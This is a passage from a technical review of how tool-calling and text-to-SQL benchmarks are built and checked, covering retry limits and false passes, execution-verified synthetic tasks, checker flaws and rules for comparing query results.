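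This design can reject a tool that runs but gives the wrong result, which Agent World Model could not do. The expected result still comes from the tool's description rather than from an independent source comparable to BIRD's queries. Yu and colleagues reuse tools that have passed, so a defect the check misses will reach every later task that needs the same tool. They report neither a limit on repairs nor the share of tools that passed, so nobody can compare their loop's efficiency with that of Agent World Model.

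They checked 100 finished tasks, and all the reference solutions ran and earned full marks. But a task could enter the collection only if its reference solution had already run and passed, so the check confirms that the results are repeatable but provides little evidence of how often the tools are wrong.

### How many attempts are worth making?

Most builders stop after three or five attempts without giving a reason. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested these limits on programming tasks, using five existing or simulated repair tools with three inexpensive models and allowing up to ten repairs. In every case the first three or four repairs brought most of the improvement. With the simplest tool, which imitates a person pasting errors into a chat, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 267 percent, the second by 92 percent and the third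 by 12 percent. From the sixth repair on, the gains were 2 percent or less.

The feedback affected these curves more than the choice of model did. One version of a tool included the tests that the code had to pass in its first prompt, while another showed test results only after a failure. The first repair increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6 percent when the model had already seen the tests and by 871 percent when it had not. After that, the two versions behaved much alike. Seeing the tests in advance mostly helps a model succeed earlier, and the same is probably true of seeing the reference query.

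*ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of figures that are missing for Live API-Bench. Its pipeline generated training examples for tool calling in three stages. It first chose the functions for each example, then had a model write a user request that needs them, and finally had a model write the calls. A model and a set of fixed rules checked each stage, and a failure led to at most three retries. The pipeline never ran the tools, but it otherwise resembles the loop above.

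Of the 11,024 examples kept, 18.1 percent needed at least one retry when the model wrote the request, compared with 2.8 percent when it chose the functions and 7.0 percent when it wrote the calls. Putting a plan into ordinary language was the hardest step, because a request can read well and still omit a value that the function requires. Of the 280 examples that never passed, 192 had repeatedly failed the model's check of meaning, 83 had failed the fixed rules and 5 had failed both.

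All these curves and tables are based on passes. Kiecker and colleagues caution that passing an automatic check doesn't guarantee the code is correct, so some of the gains from later attempts may be false passes.

### What retries do to the error rate

Let p be the probability that a candidate is right, and ε the probability that a wrong candidate passes anyway. Assume that a right candidate always passes and that the attempts are independent of each other. The probability that one attempt passes is

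$$q = p + (1-p)\varepsilon$$

The probability that an item survives when the model has up to k attempts is

$$Y_k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

and the share of survivors that are wrong is

$$w = \frac{(1-p)\varepsilon}{q}$$

The last formula does not include the number of attempts, so for items of equal difficulty, retries increase the yield without changing the error rate. Real collections contain both easy and hard items, though, and retries change the proportion of each.

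As an illustration, with invented numbers, let half of 1,000 items be easy (p = 0.9) and half hard (p = 0.1), and let ε be 0.05. An easy item passes an attempt with probability 0.905, and 0.6 percent of the easy survivors are wrong. A hard item passes with probability 0.145, and 31 percent of the hard survivors are wrong. After one attempt, the builder has 452.5 easy items and 72.5 hard ones on average. Of these 525 items, 25 are wrong, which is 4.8 percent. To get the overall error rate for any other k, one weights each group's w by the number of items that survive:

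| Attempts allowed | Yield | Wrong share of kept items | Hard share of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 14% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 7.1% | 21% |
| 3 | 68.7% | 8.9% | 27% |
| 5 | 77.2% | 11.3% | 35% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 14.0% | 44% |
| no limit | 100% | 15.8% | 50% |

Allowing five attempts instead of one adds about 247 items, and a quarter of them are wrong. This is because ninety percent of the items that fail the first attempt are hard, so nearly all the later attempts go to items on which the model is usually wrong. Retries therefore add hard items that a benchmark needs, but also many false passes.

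Making the check stricter helps more than lowering the limit on attempts. If ε falls from 0.05 to 0.01, five attempts yield 72 percent of the items, and only 2.6 percent of those are wrong. A single attempt with the weaker check yields far fewer items and has a higher error rate.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same formulas for q and w and measure the effect on mathematics problems. Human experts reviewed a sample of solutions that an automatic check had accepted. They rejected 28 percent of the solutions to problems that had needed two attempts, 35 percent for three or four attempts, and 49 percent for five to eight. The rejected solutions typically reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning, much as a wrong query can return the right number. Two language models also reviewed the solutions and missed most of these faults. For problems that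 had needed five to eight attempts, Qwen2.5-72B put the share of faulty solutions at 12.6 percent, compared with the experts' 49 percent. A builder who uses a model to estimate contamination may therefore get a figure that is far too low.

The strength of the generator also matters. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran them on a much larger set. Programs by weaker models failed the larger set more often, and some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduces the link between a model's accuracy and its false passes on three sets of coding problems. In the formulas, a weaker generator has a lower p, which raises w even if ε stays the same.

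Stroebl and colleagues also studied when to stop retrying. They assigned each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a negative value, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. In the illustration above, an attempt at a hard item produces a right candidate with probability 0.10 and a false pass with probability 0.045. Another attempt is worthwhile only if a false pass does less than 2.2 times as much harm as a right item does good. For an endpoint that serves a single question, the harm may be small, because a model that calls it as intended still gets the reference answer. The harm grows when other questions use the endpoint with other arguments.

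The assumption of independent attempts is the weakest part of the calculation. A model that has misunderstood a column will often misunderstand it again, and the same wrong endpoint always gives the same result on the same database. Five attempts that share a mistake are no more likely to pass than one, so both the yield and the contamination will rise more slowly than in the table. Feedback has the opposite effect because it leads the model to change something until the result matches. If the check also falsely failed half of the right candidates for hard items, 47 percent of the hard survivors would be wrong instead of 31 percent.

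Retries also reduce the benefit of an independent generator. In the earlier example, such a generator matched a bad reference 5 percent of the time. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one match would be 23 percent, and the share of kept items with a bad reference would rise from 0.7 to 2.5 percent.

### Which items disappear

The last column of the table shows a drawback of discarding, which is that it biases a benchmark towards items that are easy for the generator. Half of the candidates were hard, but only 14 percent of the kept items are hard with one attempt, and 35 percent with five. A model will score higher on such a benchmark than on the full set, and two models that differ mainly on hard items will look more alike than they are.

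Some loops add to this bias by steering the generator away from functions that might cause failures. *RODS* (2026) generates practice tasks for agents in up to three attempts, and every function involved in a failure goes on a blocklist for the next attempt. After certain errors, the model also receives advice to avoid functions that require authentication. This helps it produce a task that runs, but makes functions that are awkward to use rarer in the finished set.

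CrossEnv deliberately selects tasks by difficulty. After the reference solution has passed, an agent tries the task five times, and the team keeps the task only if at least two attempts succeed. This removes tasks with unclear instructions or faulty checks, but also hard tasks. If the attempts are independent, a task that the agent solves half the time has an 81 percent chance of being kept, compared with 8 percent for a task it solves a tenth of the time. This is reasonable for training, since an agent learns little from tasks it never completes. In a benchmark, the same rule would remove most of the tasks that could show whether a new model is better than the filtering agent.

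Repairing items instead of dropping them reduces the bias toward short requests and simple functions, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to pure filtering. They trained the same small model on each kind of data and tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling. The model scored 82.1 percent before this training, 82.6 percent after training on filtered examples, and 86.4 percent after training on repaired ones. Both sets started from the same number of first drafts, so the filtered set was presumably smaller too, and the difference can't be attributed to the bias alone.

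A builder can limit the damage by recording how many attempts each item took. Items that passed late are most likely to be wrong, so a reviewer with time for only a hundred should start with them. In the illustration, 25 percent of the items that passed on the second to fifth attempt were wrong, compared with 4.8 percent on the first. The discarded items are also worth reviewing, since some failed only because the generator was too weak, and a person can write the missing tool by hand.

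## How are tasks written by a language model checked by execution?

People wrote the questions in Live API-Bench, and a model or a program supplied the tools. In many newer benchmarks and training sets, a model also writes the question or task. The builder then has to make sure that the wording, the query or sequence of calls that carries it out, and the result that counts as correct all agree. Execution can test the query or calls and the result, but not the wording.

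### Three orders of construction

A builder can have a model write the question first and then a query to answer it. For the school table from the introduction, the model might write "How many schools in Fresno have fewer than 500 pupils?" Running the query shows whether it crashes or returns nothing. But if the model leaves out the county, the query still runs and returns 2, because it also counts Ash, which is outside Fresno. The benchmark then records 2 as the answer, although the correct answer is 1.

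Starting with the query avoids this mistake, but a language model may then write a question that doesn't match the query. Suppose the builder takes a query that counts the charter schools in Alameda, which returns 2, and asks the model to write it as a question. If the model writes "How many charter schools are there?", the correct answer is 3, and every tested model that gives that answer is marked wrong.

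Some tasks, such as cancelling a booking, change data instead of retrieving it. The builder of such a task needs a checker, a program that inspects the database afterwards and returns pass or fail. The builder also needs a reference solution to show that the task is possible. A language model can write both from the same instruction, and running the solution and then the checker exposes many errors in either one.

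| Order | What a successful run shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question, then query | The query works on this database | Whether the query answers the question |
| Query or calls, then question | The expected result can be reached | Whether the question describes the query |
| Reference solution and checker together | The solution satisfies the checker | Whether either does what the instruction asks |

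### APIGen: format, execution and meaning

*APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large pipeline that starts with the question. The Salesforce team collected 3,673 working functions, nearly all of them public web APIs. They gave a model descriptions of a few functions and some examples, and had it write user requests together with the calls that would satisfy them. For instance, a request for the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris needs two calls to `get_weather`. The team wanted training data, but a benchmark builder could use the same steps.

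Each draft went through three checks. A format check confirmed that the output could be parsed and that every function and argument existed. An execution check ran the calls and discarded any draft that produced an error. Finally, another language model judged whether the request, the calls and their results fitted together. The pipeline had no reference answer, so passing the execution check meant only that the calls ran. Live API-Bench was stricter because it compared results with BIRD's.

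Four models each wrote 40,000 drafts. The table gives the share that remained after each check:

| Model that wrote the drafts | Correct format | Ran without an error | Passed the check of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 96% | 83% | 66% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | about 90% | about 60% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 89% | 50% | 34% |

(The counts for Mixtral 8x7B add up to only 39,000, so two of its figures are approximate.)

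For three of the four generators, the execution check removed more drafts than the semantic check did. Among drafts that ran without an error, the semantic check still rejected 6 percent of DeepSeek-V2's, 21 percent of Mixtral 8x22B's and about a third of those from the two weaker models. In a typical rejected draft, the request had several parts but the calls dealt with only one of them.

Three people then inspected 600 of the released examples, all written by the two stronger models, and found problems in 28, or 4.7 percent. Liu and colleagues call these problems minor and credit the format and execution checks for the low rate. But all 28 examples had passed both checks, and their problems included inaccurate argument values and unnecessary calls. In a benchmark, an inaccurate argument value would make the expected answer wrong.

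The team also made 8,000 examples in which the right response is to make no call. They took examples that had passed, removed a function or a required argument that the calls had used, and changed the expected answer to a refusal. Such a label is wrong if one of the remaining functions does the same job, and execution cannot detect the error because the expected answer contains no call to run.

### SynthAPI: a checker that must first fail

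*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAPI, a pipeline that Apple researchers presented in October 2026. The pipeline generated 458,752 training tasks for 64 imitation apps, such as shops and music services. The apps have 10,472 functions in total, 60 percent of which change data.

For each task, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the instruction, the checker, the starting data and the reference solution, in that order. The checker is a Python function that takes the starting and current states of the database, along with any answer the agent gave, and returns true or false. It can also read a log of every change.

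The pipeline keeps a task only if the checker passes two tests. Let D₀ be the starting database, v the checker and π the reference solution. The requirements are

$$v(D_0) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v(\pi(D_0)) = 1$$

The checker must therefore fail on the untouched database and pass after the reference solution has run.

Suppose the instruction is "Record that Elm has 280 pupils." Elm's enrolment is NULL at the start, and the reference solution calls `set_enrolment(id=5, value=280)`. A sound checker tests that Elm now has 280 pupils and that nothing else has changed. Here is what happens to the task with various faults:

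| Fault | Checker before the solution | Checker after the solution | Task kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | passes | yes |
| Checker tests only that Elm is in the table | passes | passes | no |
| Elm already has 280 pupils in the starting data | passes | passes | no |
| Checker compares the number 280 with the text "280 pupils" | fails | fails | no |
| No function can change enrolment | fails | fails | no |
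| Checker accepts any number for Elm | fails | passes | yes |
| Checker ignores changes to other schools | fails | passes | yes |
| No function reveals Elm's id | fails | passes | yes |

The test on the untouched database removes tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. The test after the solution runs removes impossible tasks and checkers that nothing can satisfy. Neither test removes a checker that is too loose. For example, an agent that enters 28 instead of 280 passes if the checker accepts any number, and an agent that gives every school 280 pupils passes if the checker examines only Elm.

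The last fault in the table arises because Gemini can see the whole database when it writes the reference solution. The solution has to use the same public functions as an agent and may not write to the database directly, but it can use Elm's id, 5, without looking it up. An agent has to find the id by calling functions, and the two tests don't check whether it can.

The tests also miss a misreading that the checker and the solution share. For example, the instruction might be "Add 50 pupils to the largest school in Alameda" when Birch and Cedar tie for largest with 650 pupils each. If Gemini uses Birch in both programs, the task passes the two tests, but the checker wrongly fails an agent that reasonably chooses Cedar. The method description lists the checker among the inputs for the reference solution, although the prompt in the appendix doesn't mention it. If Gemini is given the checker,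 it can write a solution to fit, and their agreement is weaker evidence.

Extra data can create the same problem. To make tasks harder, Gemini adds up to three batches of realistic but irrelevant records. Its prompt requires that these records neither already satisfy the checker nor stop the solution from working. A second school called Elm would meet both requirements. The solution would still update the school with id 5, but an agent reading "Elm" would have to guess which school was meant.

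To collect training examples, Szot and colleagues then had a different model, GLM-5.2, attempt each task up to four times using only the instruction and the functions. They kept its first successful attempt and discarded tasks on which all four failed. This tests the wording more directly, because a success shows that a model that had not seen the solution could find the necessary information and do what the checker expects. This filter would remove the task in which no function reveals Elm's id, unless GLM-5.2 guessed the id.

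An ambiguous task can easily pass when the model gets four attempts, though. If GLM-5.2 chose between Birch and Cedar at random each time, it would pick Birch at least once in four attempts with probability 15/16, or 94 percent. Recording how many attempts succeed would give more information than stopping at the first success.

### StateForge: taking the target from a run

Loose checkers are less of a problem if the builder runs the calls first and records exactly what they change. Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026) do this in *StateForge*, a pipeline for long training tasks that average 69 tool calls.

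The pipeline first works out which tools depend on which. Searching for an order, for example, returns the id needed to cancel it. A program then samples a long path through these dependencies, sets up a starting database with the necessary records, and runs the calls. The difference between the database before and after the run becomes the target. After the target is set, the pipeline generates a task description that states the outcome without prescribing the calls.

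In the school example, the run changes one cell, Elm's enrolment, from NULL to 280. An agent can take any route, but it passes only if its own run makes this change and no other. Entering 28 fails, and so does giving every school 280 pupils. The task is also certain to be possible, because the example run has already made the change.

The description can still be wrong, so Fei and colleagues audit it against the target. The target must include every change requested in the description and no others, except those that necessarily follow from the description under the environment's rules. They also check for ambiguous names and for information that an agent cannot obtain. They drop or rebuild tasks that fail. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their matching is only as reliable as the task specification.

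A target made of differences also omits steps that produce no net change. In one of their examples, an audit of hotel records, the user asks the agent to remove Wi-Fi from Hotel Okura Amsterdam and then restore it. The hotel has Wi-Fi before and after, so these steps add nothing to the target, and an agent that skips both still matches it. Instructions to inspect records also add nothing, since reading doesn't change the database. The pipeline excludes tasks with no net change at all, but the tasks it keeps can still include steps that don't affect the target.

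### ToolSpace: replaying the calls

*ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also starts with the calls, but takes their order from records of agents using tools. A program links two calls if the first call's output supplied a value for the second's input, if both concerned the same object and the first changed it, or if the second succeeded after the first had failed. The resulting network covers 2,042 tools.

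To make a task, a program follows links through the network at random, favoring common ones, and executes each call as it goes. If a call fails, the program restores the previous state and tries another. One sequence on the project's website has 28 calls across six services and needed two such corrections. A language model, Kimi K3, then turns the sequence into a task that mentions no tools, and writes assertions about the final database, important intermediate states and the returned results. The pipeline replays the sequence from the start and keeps the task only if every assertion holds.

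The replay shows that the sequence is repeatable and that the assertions describe it correctly. Unlike SynthAPI, it does not require the checker to fail on the untouched database. For a sequence that sets Elm's enrolment to 280, the assertion "Dale is in Fresno" holds on replay, but it also holds on the untouched database. A task whose assertions were all of this kind would still be kept. As in SynthAPI, a model then attempts the tasks to produce training examples, but here Kimi K3 both wrote and attempted them, so it is more likely than a different model to read an ambiguous phrase as it was meant.

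Dong and colleagues added human review when they used the pipeline to make harder versions of two benchmarks, AutomationBench and τ³-Bench Banking. Three experts with doctoral-level training independently reviewed every candidate task and its assertions, and the team kept the tasks that at least two experts approved. The experts agreed 93.1 percent of the time. This left 300 tasks for AutomationBench Pro and 98 for the harder banking benchmark.

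The review took two days. With at least 398 tasks to read, an expert working eight hours a day would have had about 2.4 minutes for each one. The models tested on AutomationBench Pro made 56 to 61 calls per task on average, so a reviewer could hardly have traced a whole solution. The experts could have spotted unclear wording, but probably not a condition missing from a late step, such as step 40.

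Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.2 percent on the ordinary AutomationBench and 26.3 percent on the Pro version, and GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 50.8 to 24.7 percent. Longer tasks are harder, and all seven models made more calls on them. But longer tasks also give the task author more chances to leave something out, which should also lower scores.

### VAKRA: joining questions together

Naik and colleagues at IBM used a different method for VAKRA, the successor to their Live API-Bench. They started with endpoints that already had a question and a reference answer from BIRD, and joined them so that an agent would have to use the result of one call in the next. They extended the earlier pipeline to more than 8,000 tools in 62 subject areas.

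A program identifies named things in BIRD's questions, such as people and places, and matches them to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It links two questions when the answer to one is an argument of the other. It then follows the links to form chains, and Mistral-Large merges the questions in each chain into one.

On the school table, one endpoint might return "Dale" for the question "Which school in Fresno is a charter school?", and another might return 300 for "How many pupils does Dale have?" The merged question is "How many pupils does the charter school in Fresno have?" Running the two endpoints in order returns 300, so the reference answer comes from execution rather than a model's judgment.

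Merging the questions can fail in several ways. "How many pupils does the school in Fresno have?" omits a condition needed to identify the school, because Fresno has two. "How many pupils does Dale, the charter school in Fresno, have?" includes the intermediate answer, so only the second endpoint is needed. The chain still runs and returns 300 in both cases, so execution doesn't detect these errors. Another model, Mixtral 8x22B, therefore judges whether each merged question requires every step, sounds natural and has an answer that follows from the endpoints' responses. The team discards a question if it still fails after two rewrites.

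Some VAKRA questions also require searching documents taken from Wikipedia. The team wanted each fact to be available from only one kind of source, so that an agent could not skip a step the question was supposed to test or find two sources that disagree. A model removed documents that could answer an endpoint's question, and discarded document questions that the database could answer. One of the prompts for this filter gives the model the database's layout but not its contents. The layout shows that a table of schools has an enrolment column, but not whether the school in question is in the table, which a query would determine.

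The filter also has to be right because some questions come with a rule, such as "Do not use documents to answer questions related to movies", that can make them unanswerable. The expected response is then that no suitable tool exists. No run can confirm this, because it is true only if the filter removed every other route to the answer. GPT-5.5 got 4.9 percent of these questions right, Claude Opus 4.7 got 2.4 percent, and no model did better than 17.1 percent. Naik and colleagues conclude that models force an answer when they should decline. This is probably the main cause of the low scores, but someone would have to check by hand for remaining routes to rule out faulty items.

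### How good were the merged questions?

Naik and colleagues sampled 60 of the 869 questions that link endpoints and 60 of the 644 that may also need documents. Three annotators scored each question from 1 to 4 on several measures, including whether it introduced unsupported facts, contradicted itself, gave away an answer or contained enough information. The team counted a question as high quality if its average score was above 3. In the sample, 87 percent of the questions that link endpoints and 96 percent of those that may also need documents met this standard.

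Averaging makes this standard lenient. A score of 1 for sufficient information means the question cannot be answered. But if a linked question gets 1 on that measure and 4 on the other three, its average is 3.25 and it counts as high quality. For a benchmark, the lowest score would be more informative than the average.

The annotators gave the same score 77 percent of the time for linked questions and 90 percent for the others, but on six of the ten measures they agreed about as often as one would expect by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was between −0.09 and 0.01 on those six. Kappa can be this low when almost every question gets the top score, because chance agreement is then high too. So the low values don't show that the questions were bad, but they do mean that the annotators rarely identified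 the same questions as faulty. With only 60 questions, a result of 87 percent is also compatible with a true share anywhere from about 76 to 93 percent.

The scores of four of the models show how much harder the joined questions were:

| Model | One endpoint | Narrow tools (SEL) | General tools (SLOT) | Linked endpoints | Endpoints and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 52.4% | 26.0% |
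| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3% | 38.6% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 35.3% | 38.4% | 38.1% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.5% | 35.7% | 39.3% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

To grade a run, the team executes the model's calls again and compares the responses with the reference. A model judges the unclear cases. GPT-5.5 failed 48 percent of the linked questions, but the annotators judged that only 13 percent fell below the quality standard. Even if poor quality caused GPT-5.5 to fail all of those substandard questions, most of its failures would have another cause.

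### Why execution cannot test the wording

Suppose someone swaps the instructions of two finished SynthAPI tasks from the same app. "Record that Elm has 280 pupils" is now paired with a solution that moves Dale to another county and a checker that looks for that change. Both tests still give the same results because neither uses the instruction, but an agent that follows the instruction will fail.

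The swap would also leave StateForge's target and ToolSpace's replay unchanged. In APIGen the swapped calls would still run, and in VAKRA the endpoints would still return their answers. Execution shows that a task can be done and has a definite result, but a person or a model has to read the wording to check whether that result is correct for the task as worded.

A reader can check a task by judging its wording or by attempting it. Judging takes little compute, but the judge has to notice what is missing from a sentence that sounds complete. When a reader attempts the task, a missing condition leads to a different result, and a program can detect the mismatch by execution. An independent generator allows the same kind of check on reference queries.

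Successful attempts can also show the maximum share of tasks that are unfair. After training on SynthAPI's tasks, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model completed 69.8 percent of 100 new tasks from the same pipeline, up from 20 percent. If those passes are genuine, at most about 30 percent of the new tasks are impossible to complete from their wording. The model may have learned some of Gemini's habits of phrasing, in which case the tasks would be less clear to others than its results suggest. But it also improved from 61.5 to 81.5 percent on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark by other researchers, so it learned more than those habits.

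Failed attempts are harder to interpret, because a task may be difficult or badly worded. Dong and colleagues selected 653 tasks for further training by having a model attempt each candidate 16 times and keeping those it solved once or twice. They wanted tasks at the edge of the model's ability, but this method can also select easy tasks that are badly worded. If an easy task has ten equally plausible readings and the checker accepts only one, a model that picks a reading at random each time has a 60 percent chance of solving it once or twice in 16 attempts.

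## When do two results count as the same answer?

Admitting a tool and grading a model both end with comparing two results. A person can usually tell at a glance whether two tables give the same answer, but a program needs explicit rules for repeated rows, row order, columns, rounding and missing values. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that implementations of execution accuracy handle columns, row order and empty results differently.

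### Duplicates and row order

Suppose a model has to list the counties of the charter schools in the school table. `SELECT county FROM school WHERE charter = 1` returns Alameda, Alameda, Fresno, because two of the schools, Ash and Cedar, are in Alameda. With `SELECT DISTINCT county`, the query returns Alameda, Fresno. A set comparison treats the two results as equal. A multiset comparison counts how often each row occurs, so it treats them as different. An ordered comparison also requires the rows to be in the same order.

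| First result | Second result | As sets | As multisets | In order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda, Alameda, Fresno | Alameda, Fresno | equal | different | different |
| Birch, Cedar, Ash | Cedar, Birch, Ash | equal | equal | different |
| Birch, Cedar, Ash | Ash, Cedar, Birch | equal | equal | different |

The right verdict depends on the question. The answer to "Which counties have charter schools?" should list each county once, while the answer to "What county is each charter school in?" should have three rows. In the second row of the table, both results correctly list Alameda's schools from largest to smallest, because Birch and Cedar tie at 650 pupils. In the third row, the second result is wrong because it starts with the smallest school. An ordered comparison fails both pairs of results, and the other two rules pass both. To get both cases right, a program would have to check that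 enrolment never rises from one row of a result to the next.

BIRD compares results as sets of rows. Values within a row must be in the same positions, but column names don't matter. Spider's official script considers row order only if the reference query contains ORDER BY, and it tries the columns in every possible order. By default it also deletes DISTINCT from both queries before running them, so the two lists of counties count as equal there too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the widely used Spider script instead parses the SQL to identify the columns, and that it fails on many complex queries. Spider 2.0, a successor with company-scale databases, checks that the model returned every required reference column and allows extra columns.

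### Ties

"Which is the largest school in Alameda?" has two correct answers, Birch and Cedar. A query that sorts by enrolment and ends in LIMIT 1 returns one of them, and SQL does not specify which. A query that selects schools whose enrolment equals the county's maximum returns both. If the reference query uses one approach and the model's query uses the other, the model fails under any of the rules above.

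Pourreza and Rafiei counted the reference queries that could be affected by ties. They found 321 among BIRD's 1,534 development questions (21 percent) and 234 among Spider's 1,034 (23 percent). Most used LIMIT 1. Others selected a column without grouping by it or aggregating it, as in `SELECT county, name, COUNT(*) FROM school GROUP BY county`. SQLite returns one arbitrary school name per county for this query, whereas PostgreSQL rejects it.

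To measure the effect, Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote 252 of BIRD's reference queries and 206 of Spider's, mainly to return all tied rows. They then graded the rewritten sets against the originals. A perfect check would have given 100 percent, but BIRD's set scored 96.9 percent and Spider's 92.3 percent. About a fifth of the rewritten BIRD queries and two fifths of the rewritten Spider queries therefore gave a different result. Pourreza and Rafiei treat these scores as a loose upper limit for any model. A model that has learned to write LIMIT 1 as the annotators did could still exceed that limit by returning the same arbitrary school as the reference query.

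A builder can avoid the problem by storing several reference queries for a question. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' toolkit runs them all and keeps the model's highest score. If Birch and Cedar tie for the largest school, the accepted answers would be Birch, Cedar, or both. But someone has to notice the tie first, and each added reference is another result that a wrong query could match.

### Columns

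Column names rarely matter to the person asking, and most rules ignore them. Ignoring column order is riskier. The correct answer to "How many charter and non-charter schools does Alameda have?" is 2 and 1. A query that swaps the two counts returns 1 and 2, and a rule that tries the columns in every order marks this wrong answer correct.

Extra or missing columns can affect scores more than query quality does. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on English and Dutch questions about tables from Statistics Netherlands. One question asks how much electricity went to the culture, sports and recreation sector in Amstelveen in 2010. GPT-6's query returned only the correct figure, but it was marked wrong because the reference answer also has columns for the region, year and sector.

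It failed even under the team's lenient rule, which ignores column names and layout and compares only the values in the cells. No model scored above 16 percent under this rule when given the right tables. In each run, 17 to 53 percent of the questions had a query that selected exactly the expected data and returned exactly the expected numbers but still scored zero. These results typically differed from the reference only in their columns.

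The team then asked the models to pivot their results, which turns values such as region and year into column headings. GPT-6's lenient score on the English questions rose from 10 to 38 percent, because the lenient rule ignores headings and the reference no longer had the columns that the model tended to omit. The queries had not improved, and the number that failed to run rose from 158 to 651 across all the models.

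The lenient rule can also pass wrong answers. Alameda has three schools and Fresno two. A result that gives Alameda two and Fresno three contains the same four values, so it counts as equal.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues' toolkit can ignore differences in column choice while keeping the table's structure. It replaces the SELECT clause of the model's query with the one from the reference query and runs the modified query. If the two queries then return the same results, the model's query found the right rows, whichever columns it originally selected.

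### Numbers, missing values and empty results

Counts, averages and shares need different tolerances. Alameda's mean enrolment, for example, is 1,700 divided by 3, or about 566.667. One query may round this to 566.67, and another may use SQLite's integer division and get 566. A tolerance of 0.01 accepts only the first. A tolerance of 1 accepts both, but it would also accept 3 charter schools in Alameda when the correct count is 2. No reasonable tolerance covers a difference in units, such as 0.6 versus 60 for the percentage of charter schools, so the question has to specify the format. Auditors have found unstated format requirements in Spider 2.0-Snow and similarly rigid scripts in ELT-Bench, a benchmark of data-pipeline tasks.

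Missing values cause two separate problems, the first of which is in the queries. Fresno has two schools, Dale, with 300 pupils, and Elm, whose enrolment is NULL. SQL's AVG function skips NULL and returns 300. Dividing the total by the number of schools gives 150, which treats Elm as if it had no pupils. A comparison rule should treat 300 and 150 as different answers, because 150 is wrong when Elm's enrolment is merely unknown.

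The second problem is how the comparison treats missing values. Fresno's schools have enrolments of 300 and, for Elm, NULL. In plain Python, a missing value equals another missing value, but in SQL and, by default, in pandas it does not. A script that follows the SQL or pandas rule could mark a query as wrong even when it is identical to the reference. Replacing NULL with zero before comparing prevents this, but then a query that wrongly reports zero pupils for Elm passes.

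Empty results need a rule too, because a query with a misspelt name can return nothing and so match a correct result that is also empty. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore include a score that counts a match only when neither result is empty. This removes the accidental matches, but it also gives a model no credit for correctly finding, for example, that no school in Alameda has more than 700 pupils.

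### Accepting any result that contains the answer

Many checks avoid problems with format and columns by testing only whether the result contains the reference answer. These containment checks suit tools, which often return a label or some context along with the requested value.

The drawback of containment is that a query never fails for returning too much. The charter schools in Alameda are Ash and Cedar. A query that omits the county also returns Dale, but it passes because its result includes Ash and Cedar. `SELECT * FROM school` also passes, and would pass for any question that asks for values stored in the table. Omitting a condition is one of the most common mistakes in generated queries, and it usually adds rows, which containment does not detect. The problem is worse when the reference answer is empty, because every result contains it.

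One compromise is to allow extra columns but not extra rows. A query that returns the right schools with their ids then passes, while one without the county condition fails. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' toolkit has a score of this kind, which also allows missing columns.

A check described as requiring identical results can in practice accept a response that only contains the reference answer, as in Live API-Bench. In their main text, Elder and colleagues write that they keep only items whose calls "produce results identical to the original SQL queries". For the REST endpoints, the model Mixtral 8x22B makes this decision, and its prompt sets a looser standard. Under the prompt, the check is not a string comparison, differences in format and structure are fine, and the reference answer may be "in the" response, for example as one string within a long sentence.

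Some of this leniency was necessary, because an endpoint returns labelled data and a SQL query does not. But the prompt gives no instruction about extra rows, and it includes only the two results, not the question or the query. Suppose an endpoint for Alameda's charter schools ignores the county and returns Ash, Cedar and Dale, while the query returns only Ash and Cedar. A judge given the question could reject the match because Dale is in Fresno. Mixtral would have only the two lists and an instruction to look for the query's result inside the endpoint's. It might still answer no, since the prompt also asks whether the results "match properly". A "yes" from this judge is therefore weaker evidence than the word "identical" suggests.

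A program could have handled the difference in format by removing the labels and brackets and comparing the remaining values. For results with several rows, it could compare the rows as a multiset and leave only unusual layouts to a model.

### VAKRA's three stages

In VAKRA, Naik and colleagues use containment to test whether an agent found the necessary information, and they test separately whether it gave the right answer. Containment is better suited to checking what an agent found, because an agent may reasonably look at more data than it needs.

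In the first stage, a program reruns the agent's calls and checks whether the responses contain everything in the reference responses. A model judges the unclear cases, such as partial matches and differences in format.

Only runs that pass go on to the second stage, where a model checks that the tool responses support the agent's final answer and that the answer agrees with the reference. The prompt for the first check includes a warning that a source can contain a keyword from the answer without supporting the answer. The third stage applies to questions with a rule about which sources the agent may use. Every tool is labeled with its source type, so a program can look for forbidden calls without a model. An agent that breaks the rule fails even if its answer is correct.

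Suppose the question is how many pupils the charter school in Fresno has, and the correct answer is 300. An agent that retrieves the whole school table passes the first stage. It also passes the second if it then answers 300, but the judge should reject a list of all the enrolments. The first stage's leniency therefore does little harm as long as the second stage works.

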